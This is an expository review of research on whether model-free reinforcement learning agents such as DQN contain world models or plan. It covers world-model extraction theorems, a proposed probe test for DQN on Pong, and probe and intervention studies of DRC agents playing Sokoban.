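Liang and colleagues trained 24 copies of the final agent on each game, for 200 million frames each. The copy with the median score beat DQN's published score in 21 of 49 games, and the best copy did so in 32. The median copy reached 75% of the human tester's score in 20 games, while DQN did so in 29. The comparison is rough because DQN's score for each game came from the best version of the network during a single training run, whereas Liang and colleagues used the final version of each copy.

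In Pong, such an agent can play well using only present positions and recent movement, without computing or representing where the ball will go. A feature that detects the ball below the paddle can add to the value of "down", while another that detects that the ball has been rising can subtract from it. Together, they make the paddle wait for a rising ball instead of chasing it.

Playing these 21 games as well as DQN therefore doesn't require a network that computes transition information. The agent does need state information, which its designers supplied as features. The result doesn't show how DQN itself plays, and it doesn't extend to every game. In Breakout, Blob-PROST scores 46.7 points to DQN's 401.2. Liang and colleagues suggest that DQN does better there because it can use the whole screen, whereas their features only relate pairs of objects. They also suggest that DQN may excel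 at shooting games because it can encode velocities and predict where objects will be.

### A direct test for transition information in DQN

None of these studies tests that last suggestion or examines whether DQN's activations carry information about what each action would lead to. Researchers could do so with existing tools. They could train DQN on Pong, fix its weights and save the emulator's state at many moments of play. From each saved state, they would run the game forward once for every action and record the results with AtariARI, covering the actions DQN didn't take as well as the one it did. DQN computes the same 512 activations whichever action it takes, so each action would need its own probe.

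The most important choice is what the probe should predict. The next positions of the ball and paddle would be poor targets because a linear probe could usually compute them by addition, as in Catch.

The height at which the ball will reach the agent's side is a better target, because the ball may bounce off the top or bottom of the screen first. Suppose the playing area is 80 units high, and the ball rises 2 units per decision and reaches the agent's side after 15 decisions. A ball that starts at height 40 arrives at 70. A ball that starts at 70 would reach 100 without the wall, but it bounces at 80 and arrives at 60. The second ball starts 30 units higher but arrives 10 units lower, and no weighted sum of position and velocity can produce that reversal.

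This target doesn't depend on the agent's action. To test for the effects of actions, the researchers could use moments just before the ball meets the paddle. Where the ball hits the paddle determines its return angle, so "up", "down" and staying still can send it to different places. The probe for each action would have to predict how high the ball is when it crosses to the opponent's side.

The same probes would then need to run on several other inputs:

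| Input to the probe | What it rules out if DQN's activations do better |
|---|---|
| The four stacked frames | The probe reads the answer directly from the screen |
| The true positions and velocities | The probe makes the prediction from the present state |
| An untrained copy of DQN | Random nonlinear features are enough |
| A network trained to report present positions and velocities | Any network that locates objects well would do |
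| DQN's Q-values | The answer follows from the expected reward |

The last comparison is necessary because the Q-values can be computed from the activations and may already show that the ball will miss the paddle. The researchers could also test whether, on lost points, the activations predict how far from the paddle the ball will pass, a distance that doesn't affect the reward. Whatever the probes predict, their training and test frames should come from different episodes, since neighbouring frames are almost identical.

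Most of the saved states should resemble those in DQN's training, or a low score might only mean that the images were unfamiliar. Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, give an idea of how large this effect can be. They pretrained a network on complete Atari images without any reward, then probed it with 40% of each image hidden. The mean F1 score was 0.34, compared with 0.70 on complete images. When they also hid parts of the images during pretraining, the score was 0.64, so some of the drop from 0.70 to 0.34 came from the unfamiliar images rather than the missing information.

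If the activations beat every baseline, the researchers would next intervene on them. They would change the encoded arrival height from 60 to 20, leave the encoded present height alone, and check whether the Q-value of "down" rises relative to that of "up". Random changes of the same size should not have this effect. Because DQN has no memory, they would have to repeat the change at every decision to steer the paddle all the way. Researchers have combined probes and interventions in this way on agents that play Sokoban.

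A negative result would be less conclusive, because a nonlinear probe might find a prediction that a linear one had missed. But a nonlinear probe might also learn to compute the bounce itself instead of reading the prediction from DQN's network.

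## Must an agent that can reach many goals contain a model?

*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, shows that an agent's choices can be enough to recover its environment's dynamics, without access to its Q-values. The theorem covers goal-conditioned agents, which take a goal as input. If such an agent does well on a wide enough range of goals, an observer can compute an approximate transition function from the actions it would choose. The theorem is about whether a model can be recovered, and it holds whatever the agent's architecture or training method.

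### Goals, depth and regret

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can reach any state from any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and never randomises.

Suppose we remove the ball from Catch and make the controls unreliable, so that "left" moves the paddle one cell to the left 70% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The state is then just the paddle's position. One goal might be to touch the left wall, then the right wall, then return to the middle. This goal has depth 3, where depth is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in order. A goal can also offer alternatives, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them.

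Regret, written δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's chance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

### How a bet reveals a probability

To find out how often "left" works from column 10, the observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press "left" first and then have at most k of ten attempts to move left from column 10 succeed, or press "right" first and then have more than k succeed. It must return to column 10 between attempts but has unlimited time to do so. Since the agent can't influence how often "left" works, its only real decision is the first press, which is a bet on whether more than k attempts will succeed.

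| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

A perfect agent changes its first press between k = 6 and k = 7. The observer can find this switch by asking about each k in turn, without running the ten attempts. The algorithm in the paper takes the first k at which the agent bets on "at most k", subtracts a half and divides by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.65. Any true probability between about 0.645 and 0.742 would produce the same switch. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at k = 70, which narrows the range to 0.694 to 0.704. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

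An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong value of k, but only within limits. With δ = 0.5, it could switch anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8. It couldn't switch at k = 5, because a bet with a 15% chance of success is less than half as good as one with an 85% chance.

Each attempt adds two subgoals, one for pressing "left" in column 10 and one for the result. Together with the first press, n attempts make a goal of depth d = 2n + 1. For an agent that meets the regret limit on all goals up to depth d, the error in the estimated probability P̂ satisfies

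$$\bigl|\hat P-P\bigr|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(d-1)(1-\delta)}}=\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.7 and a perfect agent, the limit on the error is 0.145 with ten attempts and 0.046 with 100. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as a perfect one, needs 1,000 attempts to reach 0.046. Even a poor agent must therefore reveal accurate probabilities if its goals are long enough. Rare events are an exception, because if an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the limit for a perfect agent with 100 attempts is 0.003, three times the probability. The agent therefore need not have learned about that outcome.

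A second theorem concerns agents that pursue only immediate goals, which must be met in the next state. Even a perfect agent's choices put no limits on any transition probability, because the same choices would also be optimal in a world where every action has the same effect, and in that world a given transition could have any probability from 0 to 1. The agent's Q-values would provide much more information. For the one-step goals in Catch, they equal the transition probabilities, while the choices show only which action is most likely to reach the goal.

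### Testing the extraction

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agent compared a run of successes with a run of failures. With the unreliable paddle, for example, the probability of ten successes in a row is 2.8%, compared with 9% for two failures in a row and 2.7% for three. So a perfect agent would prefer two failures to ten successes, but ten successes to three failures. An observer can work out from these two choices that "left" succeeds between 69.8% and 75.5% of the time.

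The table gives the mean error in the recovered probabilities for agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, averaged over ten agents for each amount of training.

| Depth setting of the goals | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's regret limit. The extraction still worked well for agents whose average regret was low, which suggests that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary.

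However, these agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition function from its training steps and planned with it, although the extraction procedure used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but not that a model-free agent would have one. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own models. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03. It would be more informative to train a model-free network on many goals and apply the same procedure. The paper points to existing goal-conditioned agents that follow instructions of this kind and could be suitable.

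### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes three of the theorem's conditions. It extends the theorem, which already allowed chance in the environment, to agents that make random choices. The observer now looks for the k at which the agent becomes more likely to make one bet than the other. This works only if δ is below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a fair coin for every bet succeeds at least half as often as a perfect agent and reveals nothing. The error limit is also looser, at 0.08 for P = 0.7, δ = 0.2 and 100 attempts, compared with 0.05 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

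The range of goals can be much smaller, too. In the original proof, a bet on ten attempts lists all 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough. For agents that don't randomise, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the original limit of 1/√n.

The extension to partial observability is less convincing as a claim about what agents must learn. Suppose the paddle's position is invisible. After its first press, the agent can move at random, since with unlimited time it will eventually press "left" in column 10 ten times. It can't tell when it has done so, but can still choose the right bet if it has learned how often "left" works. The result depends on stating goals in terms of the true states. If every state looks the same and the goals mention only what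 the agent sees, a perfect agent doesn't need to know any transition probabilities. Cifuentes also notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids this problem by using bets about what the agent will observe after a fixed sequence of actions. A yes-or-no bet shows only whether an event is more likely than not. The observer can learn more by offering a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. If a perfect agent prefers the event to a 60% lottery but not to an 80% one, the event's probability is between 60% and 80%. Nayebi also assumes only that average regret is low, which fits the agents in the experiment better.

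Another result applies when two histories end with the same observation but require opposite, confident bets. An agent whose memory is the same after both must do badly on at least one of them. But Nayebi stresses that agents need to represent only the differences that their tasks test.

### Agents that adapt to changes

Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that pursues one goal in many altered versions of its environment, rather than many goals in one environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they prove that an agent that can do this for a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model. A causal model describes both how variables usually go together and what happens when something outside the system changes one of them.

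The proof also uses points where the best choice switches. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a pump has failed, which happens 20% of the time. An experimenter announces a plan to sabotage the pump with probability q. The chance of failure becomes 0.2 + 0.8q, which passes 50% at q = 0.375, so a perfect agent changes its guess there. An observer who sees the switch can calculate the original 20%. If the experimenter also forces a valve open and the switch moves to q = 0.2, the observer can infer that the pump fails 37.5% of the time with the valve open, so opening the valve makes failure more likely.

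Richens and Everitt consider every change that sets or shifts one or more variables without regard to the others, along with random mixtures of such changes. An observer who sees a perfect agent's choices under all of these changes can recover the causal relations and probabilities of every variable that affects the agent's score, except in finely balanced cases where a variable has no effect on the average score. If the agent has some regret, the recovered model is approximate and may omit weak causal links. Conversely, a causal model is enough to work out good choices after any of these changes.

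The theorem requires no retraining after a change and assumes the agent knows what has changed. That assumption makes the result stronger, because anything an agent needs to know for this easier task it also needs to know when it must discover the change itself.

An agent needs causal knowledge to handle changes in its environment. In Pong, for example, an agent with a causal model would know that freezing the opponent's paddle doesn't affect the ball, although the two usually move together. *General agents contain world models* points out that an agent can reach many goals without all of this knowledge. If two parts of the state change together within one time step, the transition function may not show which one affects the other. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing this, but it may fail when something interferes with one of the two parts.

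### Do the theorems apply to DQN?

DQN doesn't meet the conditions of either theorem. Its network doesn't take a goal as input, so an observer can't offer it a bet. Each network also learns from only one game's rewards. Agent57's 32 policies per game don't take goals as input either.

The theorem about changes doesn't apply to DQN for two reasons. The theorem covers agents that adapt well to changes, and DQN adapts poorly to modified games. The proof also excludes tasks in which the agent's actions change the environment in ways that affect its reward, as returning the ball does in Breakout. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this restriction, which they say mainly simplifies the proofs, but the theorem still wouldn't apply to DQN because it adapts poorly.

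The theorems therefore don't show whether DQN has a model. For example, of two agents that can only play Breakout, one might plan each move with a perfect simulator while the other looks up its moves in a table. Neither accepts other goals, so the theorem about goals doesn't apply to either, even though the first has a model.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) examines an agent with one reward, which is closer to DQN. It calculates how much an observer learns about the environment from the best policy for that reward, on average over the possible environments. With n states and m actions, the observer learns n log₂ m bits, exactly the amount needed to write down one action for each state. For a game with 1,000 states and four actions, that is 2,000 bits. If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, which could be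 any of the 1,000, writing out the dynamics takes about 40,000 bits, so the policy reveals about 5% of the dynamics.

This result applies to a perfect policy, which DQN does not learn. It suggests that choices made for one reward carry some information about the dynamics, but far too little to reconstruct them. The calculation also concerns only the policy, so DQN's activations could contain more information than its choices reveal.

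### Is the model inside the agent?

A model that an observer can compute from an agent's choices need not exist as a component inside the agent, as Richens and colleagues accept. They claim that the agent's policy encodes a model of the environment, without claiming that the agent uses it to plan or making any deeper claim about what the agent knows. They also argue that the network's activations must encode the model, because the activations determine the policy. But the observer has to combine the agent's choices on many separate bets, and the activations differ from one bet to the next, so the activations during any single choice may contain only a small part of the model.

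Even a lookup table, the obvious example of an agent without a model, can contain one if it answers these bets. To answer all the bets about one transition, the table has to store only the k at which the answer changes, and dividing that k by the number of attempts gives approximately the transition probability. The most compact table for these bets is therefore in effect a list of transition probabilities, which is a model by most definitions. The agent might still use this list only for the bets and rely on unrelated habits for everything else.

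The extraction procedure has an advantage over probes because it doesn't train a classifier, which could compute some of the information it seems to find in the agent. But the observer has to supply the list of states the goals refer to. The procedure can also miss knowledge that a probe would find. If an agent has an accurate model but makes mistakes in planning, it may choose badly, and an observer who sees only its choices would recover a poor model.

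By default, the theorem is about the environment's true dynamics, not the agent's beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that the same procedure would recover the agent's beliefs, right or wrong, if its choices were nearly optimal according to its own model. That version assumes the agent has a model, so it can't settle whether a model-free agent has one.

The paper also concludes that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. The theorem implies that if a model-free algorithm succeeds in training a general agent, the agent's policy will contain enough information to reconstruct the dynamics. It doesn't rule out training a general agent this way.

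## Do model-free agents with memory learn to plan?

The theorems leave open whether any model-free agent plans at decision time. The best evidence that some do comes from agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Unlike DQN, these agents carry activations from one step to the next, so they can keep working on the same problem before they commit to a move.

### Why Sokoban tests planning

In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right around a walled grid and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if the square beyond is free. The player can't pull boxes, so some pushes are irreversible. A box in a corner is stuck, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against the outer wall can slide along it but never leave it, so the level is lost if that box needs a target elsewhere. When this happens, the game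 continues until time runs out.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used levels with four boxes and an 8-by-8 playing area. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target therefore earns a point immediately, even if that box then blocks the way for another. An agent that looks ahead can avoid blocking the way.

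A program generated 900,000 training levels, and the researchers tested their agents on levels outside that set. Memorised moves are of little use on these new levels, but an agent might still solve them using good rules of thumb.

### The DRC agent

Guez and colleagues built an agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Its main component is the ConvLSTM, a layer whose memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square. To update a square's memory, the layer combines the current image with the stored numbers for that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Learned gates control how much of the old memory the layer keeps.

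The standard version, DRC(3,3), has three of these layers and runs them three times, called ticks, before each action. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick, so the network has nine rounds of computation per action. Information can spread one square per round, which is enough to cross the playing area. The memory carries over to the next action.

A small final network turns the memory into a policy and an estimate of the state's value. Guez and colleagues trained the whole agent with IMPALA's model-free algorithm.

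The table compares DRC with other agents on the ordinary test levels. I2A (Imagination-Augmented Agents) has a learned model.

| Agent | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network without memory | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM, with memory not laid out as a grid | 5% | 74% |

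I2A's developers had originally reported 90%, under somewhat different training conditions.

Guez and colleagues also built harder sets from levels that earlier DRC agents had failed ten times. Their best agents solved 95% of the medium levels and 80% of the hard ones. A conventional tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% of the hard levels but took 10 hours. The DRC agent took less than 48 minutes.

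"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" judges planning by behaviour: an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from limited data and do better with more time to compute. DRC(3,3) did well on all three. After training on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick. DRC(3,3) also lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained with four.

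To test whether extra time to compute helps, the researchers made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. DRC agents then solved about 5% more of the medium levels, while an LSTM without the grid layout didn't improve. The board doesn't change during these steps, so a fixed response to each board can't explain the gain. But the experiment doesn't show what the network computes in that time.

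Guez and colleagues also trained DRC on five Atari games that they thought involved planning: Alien, Asteroids, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Up'n Down. They report the best scores at the time on three games and competitive scores on the other two. DRC(3,3) clearly beat the LSTM agents on Asteroids and Up'n Down and did about as well as them on the other three. These results come from two training runs per DRC version, and they show only that the architecture can handle Atari screens. The researchers didn't examine the networks for plans.

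### Pacing before the first push

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and studied how it uses extra thinking time. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with those steps, the agent without them pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra time helped it avoid quick rewards that would have made the level unsolvable.

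The agent also sometimes paces, walking in a loop back to the same square without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. The researchers recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels, most of them starting in the first five steps. They suspected that the agent had learned to pace because pacing gave it more time to compute.

Several experiments support this explanation, showing that the time a loop took mattered more than the walk itself in most cases. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early loops disappeared. When they replaced a loop with the same number of waiting steps, in at least 60% of the levels the agent then made the same moves as it had after the loop, for at least 30 steps.

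They also trained new agents that could wait for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more these agents waited, while the total time they spent waiting or looping stayed roughly constant. However, the share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60%, so the change did more than replace looping with waiting as a way to gain time.

### Reading a plan from the memory

A network could use extra time without forming a plan, so Bush, Chung and colleagues examined the internals of a DRC(3,3) agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their definition of decision-time planning requires the agent to predict the consequences of the actions it considers, but doesn't require a separate model.

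They probed the network for two facts about every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can take the value up, down, left, right or never.

Suppose a box will travel two squares to the right and then one square down. The correct labels for box pushes are "right" on its starting square, "right" on the next and "down" on the one after that. Squares that no box will leave are labelled "never". The researchers can assign these labels only after the game ends, because they depend on what the agent did.

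Each probe takes as input the 32 numbers stored for one square in one layer and scores each of the five labels. It has only 32 × 5 = 160 weights, which are the same for every square, so it is too small to search for a route. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 games on different levels.

For comparison, they trained probes on the agent's input instead of its activations, and these did far worse. Letting the activation probes also read the neighbouring squares, which raised the number of weights to 1,440, made little difference. The network therefore stores its expected moves for a square in the memory for that same square.

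This baseline is easy to beat, though, because a probe that reads the input for one square can detect only what that square holds, such as a wall or a box. The activations for the same square can combine information from the whole board. An untrained DRC would be a fairer comparison. Results from different points in training partly make up for the lack of this comparison. As training went on, the probes became more accurate, and at about the same time the agent began to benefit from thinking steps. An untrained network's random connections alone are therefore unlikely to explain the probes' success.

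The decoded arrows usually join up into routes from boxes to targets. They also change before the agent acts. In one example, the arrows first showed a direct route for a box, then a longer one after the direct route proved impossible. In another, the network switched which box would go to which target.

To measure such changes, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps in 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded arrows matched the agent's later moves better over these ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar improvement during pacing. At the start of a loop, their box probe had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at similar times when the agent wasn't looping. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 points otherwise. The decoded plans also grew faster during loops, by about two squares per step instead of 1.4.

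The probe scores measure how well the arrows predict what the agent does. They don't directly measure whether a plan is good, because an agent could form a bad plan and follow it. The examples in which a possible route replaces an impossible one are better evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but the researchers chose them by eye.

### Changing the plan

If the arrows are part of the agent's decision, changing them should change its route. Bush and colleagues tested this on levels built with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's memory at each square on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction that leads into it. They left the rest of the long route unmarked.

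The two routes were for the agent in one group of levels and for a box in another. Each group had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The baseline used random patterns of about the same size.

| Layer | Agent's route: probe pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
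|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns often worked too, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can drive the agent off it. But their success varied widely from pattern to pattern, and the probe patterns did much better, especially in the third layer. Since the researchers marked only the start of the long route, the network had to fill in the remaining moves itself, which a stored habit of taking the short route wouldn't let it do.

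These levels were simple, and in the box levels three of the four boxes stood next to their targets. Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise intervention on hard levels, changing the network's expected move at one square and checking whether the agent or box moved accordingly. For boxes, this worked 49% of the time on average, or 82.5% when they counted success in any alternative direction that didn't obviously ruin the level. For the agent's moves, the figures were 7% and 21%.

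The planned box moves therefore seem to matter more than the planned steps, perhaps because where the agent has to push largely determines its steps. After an intervention ended, the network often replaced the imposed plan with a better one.

### Searching from both ends

The decoded routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it can greatly reduce the number of paths to consider. If every step offers three ways to continue, there are 729 six-step paths, but two searches that meet in the middle need to consider only 27 three-step paths each, or 54 in total. DRC extends several routes at once because its layers update every square at the same time.

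*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced this process to the network's weights. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers taken across all the squares, so it forms a map of the board. Some channels correspond to pushing a box in a particular direction. If the "box right" channel is active at a square, the network's plan includes pushing a box right from there. The researchers could read the plan from these channels without training a probe.

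In an idealised example of how a plan grows, a box is in column 2 and its target is in column 6 of the same row. The image first activates the "box right" channel at column 2 and at column 5, from which a push to the right would reach the target. One set of weights then copies activity one square to the right, from column 2 to column 3, and another copies it one square to the left, from column 5 to column 4. The two parts now meet, so the channel contains the complete plan of four pushes to the right.

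Other weights start a turn when a path can't continue straight ahead. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path that runs into them. This weakens the path and lets another take its place, much as a conventional search program backtracks from a dead end. When the researchers forced the activity at a wall to be positive on a test level, the network planned a route through the wall.

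When a box had two equally short routes, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they had trained separately, so the mechanism isn't unique to one training run.

The memory of these plans matters for performance. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 represent paths. When the researchers erased what these 59 had carried over from the previous step, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the success rate by 41.3%.

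### How much of this is the architecture?

DRC's memory suits Sokoban well. It has a memory cell for every square of the game's grid. Neighbouring cells exchange information, which fits a game where a push affects only nearby squares, and every cell uses the same weights, just as the same rules apply across the grid. In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) compared DRC with several agents on Sokoban, including the model-based MuZero and Dreamer-v3. DRC solved 93% of levels after 50 million frames, while the other existing agents solved at most 45%. Chung and colleagues attribute DRC's lead to a "well-suited prior for the game".

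As Guez and colleagues stressed, DRC uses only standard components and isn't modelled on any particular planning algorithm. They gave it a memory in which routes are easy to represent and extend, but its weights started out random, and training on reward produced the rules for pushing, turning and stopping at walls.

Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC without extra ticks, in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, a simplified maze game. Planning therefore doesn't require any one of extra ticks, recurrent memory or Sokoban's rules. But all these networks process grids with convolutions, and Bush and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

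### Does DRC predict the game or its own moves?

A label such as "a box will leave this square to the right" depends on both the game's rules and the agent's choices, since the box moves right only if the agent pushes it that way. A network could predict the label by learning what the agent usually does on similar boards, without predicting what would happen if the agent pushed down instead.

The probes can't distinguish these explanations, because they are trained only on moves that the agent eventually makes. To test for transition information, researchers would also have to probe for actions that the agent rejects, as in the proposed test for DQN. The interventions provide some of the missing evidence, since the network completed a long route that it wouldn't normally have taken. The weights provide more, because they apply the same rules about movement and walls to every candidate path,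 including those that the network later abandons.

These rules cover only part of the game's dynamics. The weights encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right and that a wall stops it, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as "part of a learned transition model". They haven't shown that the network predicts complete future boards. It does handle some interactions between moves. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, one channel holds the later push until the agent has made the earlier one. Another 21 channels have no clear interpretation and could encode some of the missing dynamics.

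The network can do this kind of planning with an incomplete transition function. To check whether a corridor is open, it can follow one box and ignore everything else on the board. The planned route may fail when another box blocks it, which is one reason a partial model can produce good plans on easy levels and bad ones on hard levels.

How the network evaluates its plans is less clear. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. Their 2025 paper shows that paths do compete. The agent loses points for each step, but the strength of a path doesn't reflect its length. A shorter path tends to win because its two ends meet sooner. The network therefore favours paths that connect quickly and avoid walls, without calculating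 how many points each would earn.

This is a simple form of evaluation, but it uses predicted consequences, since a path loses strength because it would run into a wall. Together with the interventions, this makes DRC a good example of a model-free agent that plans at decision time, using a partial model of how boxes move.

### Foraging agents and blind navigators

Agents with a less specialised memory also show behaviour that suggests planning, but the evidence is weaker. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents with a 512-unit recurrent memory in ForageWorld, a survival game with a new 96-by-96 map in every episode. The agent sees only a 9-by-11 window and has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Eating uses up the food in a patch, so the agent has to leave and come back later.

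The trained agents first explored in widening loops, then returned by direct routes to patches they had visited. They preferred patches where they had eaten less. Agents without memory did much worse. These results are good evidence that the agents remember places, but an agent that remembers a location and habitually heads toward it could return directly without comparing routes.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also describe a method for decoding an agent's future position from its memory, but the agent's present position and direction may be enough to predict where it will be a few steps later, as with the ball in Catch. In some runs, the researchers also trained the network to output the agent's position. Performance in large arenas fell without this extra training, so reward alone didn't produce all the spatial information those agents used.

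In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in virtual copies of real houses. The agents received the goal's coordinates and their own position and direction, but no images and no signal when they hit a wall. They reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never visited, while agents without memory almost never succeeded.

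A linear probe detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. The researchers could also decode maps of the free space from the agent's memory. To test whether agents can use this information, the researchers let one agent complete a journey, then copied its memory into a second agent with the same start and goal. The second agent did much better than it did without the copied memory. It also took shortcuts, skipping detours the first agent had made.

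Such a map contains some transition information, because the position of a wall determines whether "forward" will move the agent. The transplant shows that the second agent's choices depend on the stored information, but not that the agent compares possible routes before it moves. Its memory might instead hold something closer to an improved set of directions, especially since Wijmans and colleagues found that it forgets detours that don't help it reach the goal.

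### The two-step task

Psychologists use the two-step task to tell model-based choices from model-free ones. Suppose a player chooses between A and B. A usually leads to a red room and B to a blue one, but each occasionally leads to the other room. The player may then receive a reward, and the chance of a reward in each room changes over time.

Simple model-free learners and model-based learners respond differently to a reward that follows an unusual transition. If the player chooses A, lands in the blue room and is rewarded, the model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, whereas the model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to the blue room.

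| After choosing A | Simple model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Red room, reward | Favours A | Favours A |
| Red room, no reward | Favours B | Favours B |
| Blue room, reward | Favours A | Favours B |
| Blue room, no reward | Favours B | Favours A |

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a recurrent network on a version of the two-step task with A2C, a model-free algorithm. They were aiming for meta-learning, in which slow changes to the weights during training produce a network that can adapt quickly through its memory alone. The trained network's choices looked model-based by the usual standards of neuroscience. A 2018 paper by Wang and colleagues used such networks to model the prefrontal cortex, and *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) lists model-based behaviour on the two-step task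 among the findings that the 2018 paper reproduced.

The behaviour doesn't require decision-time planning, because a network could learn the rule in the right-hand column of the table from many episodes. After a reward, the rule is to repeat the choice if the transition was usual and switch if it wasn't. This rule depends on the task's transition probabilities, but the network doesn't have to simulate either room before it chooses.

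*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) gives a related explanation, in which the network's memory acts as a belief state, a summary of what its experience so far implies about the current task's hidden features. In the two-step task, the hidden feature is which room currently gives more reward. A reward in the blue room is evidence that the blue room is the better one, however the player got there, so choosing B is the best response. The network has to keep track of this evidence, which is state information, but it can learn during training how to respond to it.

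### What carries over to DQN

DRC shows that model-free training can produce a network that plans, so we cannot rule out planning in DQN just because it is model-free. But DQN lacks most of what allows DRC to plan.

Because DQN has no memory beyond its four input frames, thinking steps can't improve its choice, and pacing would not give it useful computing time. It also can't save a plan to continue later, so it would have to form any plan again from the screen at every decision.

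The ResNet results suggest that a network without memory could still plan within a single forward pass. But Guez and colleagues' ResNet for Sokoban has 27 convolutional layers, while DQN has three. In DQN, a path starting at the ball and one starting at the paddle could often meet only in the 512-unit layer. This leaves little room for extending, comparing and revising paths, though a short prediction might fit.

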